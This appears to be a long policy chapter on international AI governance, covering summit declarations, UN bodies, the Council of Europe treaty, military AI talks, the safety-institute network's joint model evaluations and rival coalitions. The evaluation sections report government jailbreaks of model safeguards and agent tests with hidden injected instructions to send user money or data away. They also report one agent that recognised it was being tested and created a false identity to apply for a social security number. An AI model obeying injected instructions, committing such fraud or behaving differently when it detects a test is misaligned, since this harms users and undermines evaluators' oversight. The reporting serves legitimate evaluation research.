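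All three came together again in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration appeared a day later than expected, and the United States and China both backed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It initially had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations and contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text and lists Russia and Iran among the signatories. The signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives on access, skills, science and energy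 efficiency. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk".

| Text | Countries | US | China | UK | Most specific promise on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identify shared risks and write national policies |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Support safety institutes and joint research |
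| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 | Yes | No | Yes | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 | No | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The table only counts countries. It leaves out New Zealand's late signature of the Bletchley text but includes the three countries that joined the New Delhi text in the days after the summit.

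### Did signatures rise as the promises weakened?

The number of countries signing tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the already thin content on severe risks disappeared. The weaker texts may have attracted more signatures, but the hosts also invited more countries. Bletchley was a small gathering by invitation, whereas people from more than 100 countries came to Paris, so the list of signatories would probably have grown whatever the text contained.

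One way to remove this effect is to follow the 28 Bletchley countries through the later summits. Of these, 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, about three quarters signed in Paris, and 26 signed in New Delhi. Support within the original group fell in Paris, as the safety content weakened, and then recovered. Nearly all the growth in signatories since 2023 has come from countries that were not at Bletchley, few of which could build a dangerous system soon.

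Seoul doesn't fit the simple explanation either, because the more specific of its two texts attracted more signatures, probably because of who took part in which session. None of the five texts required difficult sacrifices, so a refusal to sign is evidence of politics and disagreements over wording more than of how much a government would give up for safety.

The choices of the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, are more informative. Only two of the five texts have both their signatures. The first acknowledges catastrophic risk without saying at what point a risk becomes catastrophic, and the second does not mention it. China did not join when ministers in Seoul started to define severe risk, though it may have had other reasons. The leaders in Seoul promised to promote "democratic values", which the Chinese government could hardly sign, and the ministers accepted a role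 in promoting credible outside evaluations of the models developed in their countries. Such evaluations raise the question of access to models, where Beijing has most to hide. But the evidence does not show which objection mattered, and a leading power may reject a text that is not strict about safety, as the United States did in Paris.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit. The summit aims to develop lasting "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction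 for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Neither announcement mentions a treaty or a return to the Seoul thresholds. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

### A UN panel and a yearly conversation

The UN General Assembly created two standing bodies that can work without every government agreeing on policy. One is a group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the other is a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their rules. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

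The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but cannot recommend a particular rule. Governments approve the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line, but under resolution 79/325 the AI panel needs no such approval, which makes it harder for a government to soften its findings. At most two members may have the same nationality or employer, so the United States and China together can supply only four of the 40. This limit helps the panel's standing with other countries, but it also restricts the number of members from the two countries where most advanced AI work takes place.

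The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but appointing the panel's members was more contentious. According to the United Nations, 117 states voted for the Secretary-General's list on 12 February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

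The American vote did not stop the panel, which needed only a majority. Its members can read published research without any government's permission. The panel's weakness is that the resolution gives it no power to demand the evidence that companies hold.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A week earlier, the panel had warned in a preliminary report that present safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance, in the words of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres wanted any future agreement to put safety first, above all the safety of children.

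The Dialogue's rules allowed nothing stronger. It lasts two days at most, and its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards, so governments do not have to agree on a text. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions beforehand. Most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, by which they meant help with computing power, skills and access to AI. Many governments apparently see being left behind as a more pressing danger than an AI system escaping control. That is a reasonable view for a country with no advanced AI industry, but it means that a forum where every state has an equal seat will spend much of its time on issues other than the risks that AI-capable states create.

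In Geneva that week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN also launched a commission of more than 40 political leaders, officials and executives, including people from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its job is to widen access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role.

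The second Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs have a slightly stronger mandate, because they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly may then decide whether and how to continue both.

The Security Council has more power than the Assembly, since it can impose obligations on every UN member. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on AI's risks on 23 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so a binding one would need the same two governments as any smaller agreement, and they would have to settle their differences first.

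When President Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen that November, Xi Jinping asked for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He did not propose a plan for global rules, although in July he had called for shared international rules and technical standards. China supports the UN process more warmly than the United States does. This support has not yet required any sacrifice, because the process has not produced a rule that Chinese companies would have to obey.

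### A treaty for reluctant parties

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only one of these texts that creates legal obligations. The organisation's members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

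A state that joins the Council of Europe treaty must make sure AI systems are used in ways consistent with human rights and democratic processes. It must offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and set up procedures to assess and reduce risks. It must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though it decides this for itself.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted to limit it to public bodies, with other states free to go further, while the EU wanted to cover companies as well. Under the compromise, every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it joins, it declares whether it will apply the treaty's own duties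 to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can include laws it already has.

This is close to Gilligan's solution of giving each state its own obligation. The EU can hold its companies to strict rules while the United States relies on lighter ones under the same treaty. This is sensible for discrimination in hiring software or welfare decisions, because people in Europe gain protection even if Americans do not. But it works poorly for dangers that cross borders, since most of the companies training the largest models would be subject to the lighter rules.

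The convention's exemptions support the same conclusion. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

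That last exemption matters more for AI safety than the drafters may have expected. Companies run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal exercise. A lawyer could argue that such a test falls under the exception to the exemption, and is therefore covered by the treaty. But a foreign government that agreed could do little more than ask for talks, because the treaty has no court or inspectors. Its parties report to one another at a regular conference.

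The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Those three could be Andorra, Iceland and San Marino. Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, the convention gives no single government the power to block its entry into force. But this means that its entry into force would not assure any AI-capable state that its rivals had accepted limits. An agreement to hold back on dangerous systems would need to provide that assurance, whereas a human rights treaty can work without it, because a state that treats its own citizens well loses little if another state does not.

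Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Signing expresses only an intention to join, and the treaty had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The United States signed under President Biden, and nothing in President Trump's statements suggests that he will ratify it. China can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

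The treaty's design worked at the signing stage. Both the United States and the European Union signed, which few other AI treaties could have achieved. The negotiators won both signatures by leaving out most of what an AI safety agreement would have to contain.

### Military AI

Because both the UN bodies and the convention exclude military matters, governments have discussed them at separate meetings on "responsible AI in the military domain", known as REAIM. The resulting texts are political promises without legal force. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. Natorski quotes its opening claim that AI "is influencing and changing our world fundamentally", which is not a commitment. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action".

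At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China declined to sign.

These meetings fit the predicted pattern better than the civilian summits do. As the texts became more detailed, the leading military powers left one after the other, and most other participants eventually withheld their support too. Three meetings are not much evidence, and worsening relations between the United States and Europe by 2026 could explain part of the drop in support. Still, a state's military advantage depends directly on what it agrees to give up, and support fell well before anybody proposed a binding limit or an inspection.

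### Deadlock, and what broad forums are still good for

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, concluded that better-designed summits and clearer principles would not solve the problem. They name the rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle, along with several others.

International organisations mostly cannot enforce anything, and they work by consensus, so negotiators drop whatever any party objects to. The American withdrawal from climate accords and the World Health Organization has weakened them further. Poorer countries depend on the United States or China for chips and models, so they are reluctant to press their suppliers for strict rules. Regulators have far less money and knowledge than AI companies. When Britain announced its AI safety institute in 2023, it gave the institute £100 million over two years,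 which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than a leading AI company spends in a week. Governments also disagree about what AI systems can do and whose evidence to trust, and a rule about severe risk is useless if the parties cannot agree on whether a given model poses one.

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 broke such a deadlock by leading to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. They want governments to prepare texts in advance for a similar crisis.

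The break-ins by AI agents later in 2026 were a partial test of this idea. The United States and China did not join the wider appeal for binding measures, but they announced their incident channel. Alarm seems to have moved them towards bilateral cooperation and not towards a global agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that nothing on the scale of Chernobyl has happened yet, but there is no obvious reason why the response to a larger scare would start differently.

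The history they recount also gives a reason to keep the broad forums going. They find that governments respond best to a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and they acknowledge that broad talks show willingness and make later cooperation easier. Defenders of the UN process can use both points.

Diplomats need wording that rivals have already accepted. At Bletchley the United States and China both acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, so neither has to concede the point again in a later negotiation. Natorski finds that texts from the UN's resolutions to the Bletchley Declaration repeatedly pair each danger with an opportunity. Governments can agree to such sentences because they leave open which should take priority. The Seoul ministers' description of a model that evades human oversight is more useful, since negotiators could turn it into a definition,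 but China has not accepted it.

Evidence from a trusted panel that belongs to neither rival could do more. It could narrow the uncertainty about dangerous thresholds that, in Mengesha's account, undermines cooperation, and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the panel's warnings as an American tactic, or Washington as a Chinese one. But Washington has already rejected the panel's mandate, so the findings may carry the least weight there, where they matter most. A yearly report is also slow for this technology, and Stokel-Walker reports that the panel's own members fear the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late for them to act on it.

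The argument from legitimacy is the strongest of these, and it applies even if a small group does the bargaining. That group would still need other states for supporting tasks such as tracking chips, and those states have more reason to help if they had some say in the rules. In February 2026, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that the United States had forced a vote on the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva meeting that AI is too consequential for a few to shape it. A deal between Washington and Beijing would face that objection everywhere, and the two governments could answer part of it by bringing the deal to the Assembly for endorsement. But they would have to agree first, because the UN cannot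 produce the deal while either of them refuses.

The multilateral effort is therefore still active, but it has stalled in how much its agreements would change what AI-capable states do. More states take part than in 2023, and the UN has a new scientific panel. The summits' most specific commitment on severe risks came in May 2024, when ministers promised to work on thresholds. The two summit texts since then do not take up that work.

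Governments can resume this work twice in 2027, at the Geneva summit in June and in the consultations around the New York Dialogue, and neither requires a treaty. Agreement between the United States and China on even one threshold, such as the point at which a model can copy itself without permission, would go further than anything they have both signed. It would also have to get through a process in which most governments have asked for other things first.

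## The network of AI safety institutes

Since 2024 a small group of governments has been working through their *AI safety institutes* on common ways to measure how dangerous a model is. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The group grew out of a partnership between two countries and now includes nine countries and the European Union.

### The British and American tests

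Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding to develop tests for the most advanced models together, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and consider exchanging staff. They would share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts matter here because an institute sees an unreleased model only under an agreement with the company that built it.

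Within months the institutes were doing more than they had promised in the memorandum. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access and shared its findings with the developer before the model's release. The table combines results from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. "Best rival" is the highest score among the models the institutes used for comparison.

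| Test | Claude | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The American and British institutes' tests gave different impressions of whether o1 was unusually good at hacking. It scored ten percentage points higher than the best other model tested in the American tests, but ten points lower in the British ones. The institutes used different tasks, and ten points on the American test is only four challenges. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools, so both teams had to adapt their set-ups.

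Both institutes also tried to get past Claude's safeguards with *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and usually succeeded. Neither could have stopped the release on those grounds, and in their technical report US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release. The report also includes US biology tests, in which Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of research questions but beat them on DNA and protein sequences once it had specialist software. The UK chose not to publish its own biology results for either model.

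The tests did change some safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the two institutes early versions of its defences, models with the protections removed and internal documents about how the defences worked. The government testers found several ways past the defences. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards in response to one of them. The company has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but its account is specific about what failed. Testers with less access would probably have found fewer weaknesses.

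### Ten members and very few rules

Governments announced their plan for a wider network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The network began work in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as host and first chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported.

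The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) contains no rule for admitting members. It describes members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", and it builds on a statement of intent from Seoul. Of the ten countries behind the Seoul statement, all but Germany and Italy became founding members of the network. The EU also became a founding member, as did Kenya, which was not part of the Seoul statement.

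China had not signed the Seoul statement, and in late 2024 it had no single government institute of the same kind. That may be enough to explain its absence without any formal decision to exclude it. But security would have been an obstacle in any case, because the American institute also had a national security role and could not easily treat a Chinese institute as an ordinary partner. At the same meeting, the American government announced a task force on AI and national security, led by its safety institute and including the National Security Agency. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the task force aimed to keep America's lead in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation.

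The mission statement covers four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion). The text on each begins with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". There are no dues, votes or procedure for leaving. The members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria are uncontroversial, and they don't include a threshold for unacceptable risk.

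### Getting three institutes to the same number

The first joint exercise was deliberately easy. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. Leading models already did so well on both that the scores said little about their abilities. The purpose was to see whether three competent teams would measure the same thing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results side by side:

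| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why the mathematics results differed. The differences came from how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and from limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the teams fixed these problems.

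The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Neither approach was a mistake, but the choice between them changed the score by up to nine points. If a treaty had set a limit at a score of 80, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. Any agreement that relies on thresholds would therefore have to specify the testing method as well as the score.

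Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The first results appeared in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and each institute had people check the answers in the languages its staff knew. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

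One model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, with jailbreaks the weakest area, although English scored lower than other languages on privacy. Testers often use a second AI model to grade the answers because people are slow and expensive. The more useful finding was that this model's grades differed from those of the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

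Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violations had become harmless because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published when the Network met in Vancouver in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Britain led the tests of hacking, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office.

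In the fraud and leakage strand, two agents each received 156 tasks per language and simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Averaged across languages, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, far below the results for chatbots.

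These figures probably overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not manage it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that kind of breakdown. The sample was also small, with a single run for each model and language. Seah and colleagues put more weight on what they learned about method:

- **Automated judges did worse with agents than with chatbots.** Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient.
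- **Some agents noticed the test.** One created a false identity and applied for a US social security number with it, while remarking that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.
- **The choice of test mattered more than the settings.** In the hacking strand, the set of challenges affected success rates more than anything else the teams varied. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference.
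- **Extra effort soon stopped paying.** Neither hacking agent gained much from a budget above a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Five attempts at each task gave nearly as reliable a result as ten.

The last two findings come from only two models, both openly available and neither very good at the harder challenges. A stronger model might well make use of a larger budget.

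The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking strand used challenges that the US institute had adapted.

### Why it survived a change of government

The US administration that had founded and chaired the Network left office in January 2025, and its successor was far more hostile to AI regulation. By the middle of the year, the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

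The Network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain in the new role of Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as before, including the United States.

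A treaty might have forced Washington to choose between ratifying and withdrawing, whereas with the Network officials only had to agree on a new name. The Network is self-enforcing in Barrett's sense because each member contributes some staff time and gets better tests in return, so it has no reason to leave. Outsiders can read most of the results for free, but only members help decide what counts as good practice. Members give up no revenue or military strength by taking part, so they don't face the temptation to defect that undermines deeper agreements.

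The United States still participates in the network, though less than it did. In early 2026 the members agreed on a list of sound practices and open questions in automated testing. UK AISI published the list in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the US agency NIST published it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

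The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document's advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping records. Much of this advice addresses problems from the first exercise. The next round of guidance will focus on agents.

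To survive, the Network changed how it described its work. In 2024 its founders wrote about minimising harm from advanced AI. Its 2026 guidance is for independent testing organisations, and the stated purpose is to support "trusted adoption". The technical work has changed less than the description, and a government that wanted to enforce a safety threshold would need the same methods. But membership has never required states to make significant sacrifices, so the Network's survival is weak evidence that a small group could hold states to a commitment they disliked.

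The Network also has no power over companies. Anthropic calls its work with the American and British governments voluntary, and the access it describes went to their institutes under separate agreements. The mission statement does not extend such access to Kenya or South Korea, and participants in the three exercises did not report testing any model before its release. Some members have stronger powers at home. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, but that power comes from EU law and the Commission cannot transfer it to other members. If an institute found that a model was about to become dangerous, the Network could help it check the measurement but could not delay the release or require the developer's government to act.

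### Whether to bring in China

The Network includes the United States and several states that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, but not China, which has the second-largest AI industry. China's absence matters a great deal for dangers that any single capable state can cause, though in most fields a group of ten could manage without one country.

The joint exercises provide the best argument for including Chinese institutions. Three friendly institutes that met every week and tested the same model still got reading scores more than nine points apart. American and Chinese testers who never compare methods would probably differ by more, and each side could suspect the other of choosing its method to get the answer it wanted. It would be much easier to compare methods now, on models that matter little, than during a dispute about a dangerous one. Chinese participation would also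 improve the checking of Mandarin and Cantonese answers, which staff in Australia and Canada have been doing.

The objections concern the sensitive information that testers hold. A serious test of hacking or biological ability contains working examples of what it measures. The techniques that bring out a model's full ability are also useful to anyone who wants a more capable model. Institutes that test safeguards learn exactly where they fail, and Anthropic has given its government testers unprotected models and design documents. If companies thought such material might reach Beijing, they could withdraw the access that the most useful tests depend on. Leaked test questions also lose their value, because a developer can train its model on the answers. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods in general but for withholding sensitive biological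 and hacking data and details of jailbreaks.

These are strong reasons to keep Chinese institutions out of tests of unreleased models, but they matter little for an exercise like the first one, which used public questions and a public model. Including Chinese institutions in the multilingual tests would also reveal little, because the organisers have already put the data online and Chinese researchers can rerun those tests today without joining. By taking part, they would gain access to the stage at which teams share their code and logs with each other, which is how the first group traced the gap in its mathematics scores. A Chinese institution could join that stage as an observer, with no right to see anything else.

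It is less clear who would represent China. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies, including Tsinghua University, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the institutes abroad. The association is made up of existing organisations and is not a government testing agency, so it is uncertain whether it could speak for the Chinese government or get access to Chinese companies' unreleased models. The government may also have little interest in joining a network that the United States founded and Britain coordinates.

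The Network has had little contact with China. NIST's plans for the San Francisco meeting included scientists from governments outside the Network, but no Chinese body was on the member list in July 2026. The American institute has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without Chinese cooperation, since anyone can download them. It judged them less capable and less secure than American models, but Beijing can easily dismiss that finding because China had no part in the testing. Washington and Beijing now plan an exchange on testing, which would let them compare methods without the consent of the Network's other nine members. Those nine have spent two years learning how such comparisons go wrong, but they would have no way to check the results.

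## Coalitions that leave out the United States, China or both

The network of safety institutes includes the United States but not China. Each country now also belongs to a larger coalition without the other. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Some researchers focus instead on *middle powers*, states with enough economic or technical strength that they could put pressure on both the United States and China.

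Neither existing coalition focuses mainly on safety, but Pax Silica's members make many of the parts that advanced AI depends on, and the Chinese organisation has quickly signed up dozens of governments. Groups like these could perhaps take on safety rules later, since a safety agreement would need both key suppliers and broad membership.

### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including India. About half the newcomers joined around a summit in Washington in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes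 list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new countries.

The signatories want to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They plan to rely less on vulnerable suppliers, expand production in countries they trust and encourage investment in one another's industries. These are political aims, which the members make concrete through separate agreements and investment projects.

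The US State Department called Pax Silica a partnership that was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The same statement named "coercive dependencies" as the problem to solve, and Jewish Insider describes the goal as reducing the world's dependence on China. China could hardly join a group with that goal. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) says some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

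None of these aims concerns dangerous AI systems. When the State Department talks about protecting the capabilities behind AI, it means keeping them available to friendly countries. The group's only text on AI policy, the separate AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's summary. ITIF counts 35 countries supporting the statement, ten more than have signed the Declaration.

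Pax Silica's membership is more promising than its texts. Japan and South Korea, which supply essential chip-making materials and memory, were among the first seven signatories. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, alongside Canada, the EU and the OECD, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, was not among the first seven signatories. If these governments ever wanted to sell chips only to buyers who met safety conditions, they would already have a forum for arranging it.

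### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its organisation in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

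Asia Times (2026) reported that China had "forged AI partnerships with 28 nations" at that week's conference. The number matches the 28 other signatories, so these were probably not separate bilateral deals.

The full list of signatories in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

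Russia's government has accepted the agreement too. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree of acceptance, so the organisation as a whole may start later.

The published descriptions cover members' planned joint work in some detail but include very little about their obligations. According to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), the organisation is meant to bring technical standards closer together, make AI products compatible and encourage open-source development. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement, which covers governance, standards and safe development "for civilian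 purposes only". None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a duty to admit inspectors or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Members seem to have joined for access and trade. China's foreign ministry said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that taking part would help promote Russian products abroad. The agreement therefore seems easy for most members to keep, which would explain how it gained 38 signatures in less than four months.

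The United States is absent by choice, at least formally. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes a body open to all sovereign states. That makes it multilateral in form, whereas Pax Silica is plurilateral. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In practice, China is the only leading AI developer among the known members, and none of the others controls a chip-making bottleneck comparable to ASML's or TSMC's.

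Some of the smaller members could still matter for safety. Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam have all signed, and Asia Times reports that Chinese companies have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit training, they would need the countries that host foreign data centres to check who was using them. China could ask for that help through the organisation, where it already meets several likely hosts.

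### Nordhaus's climate club

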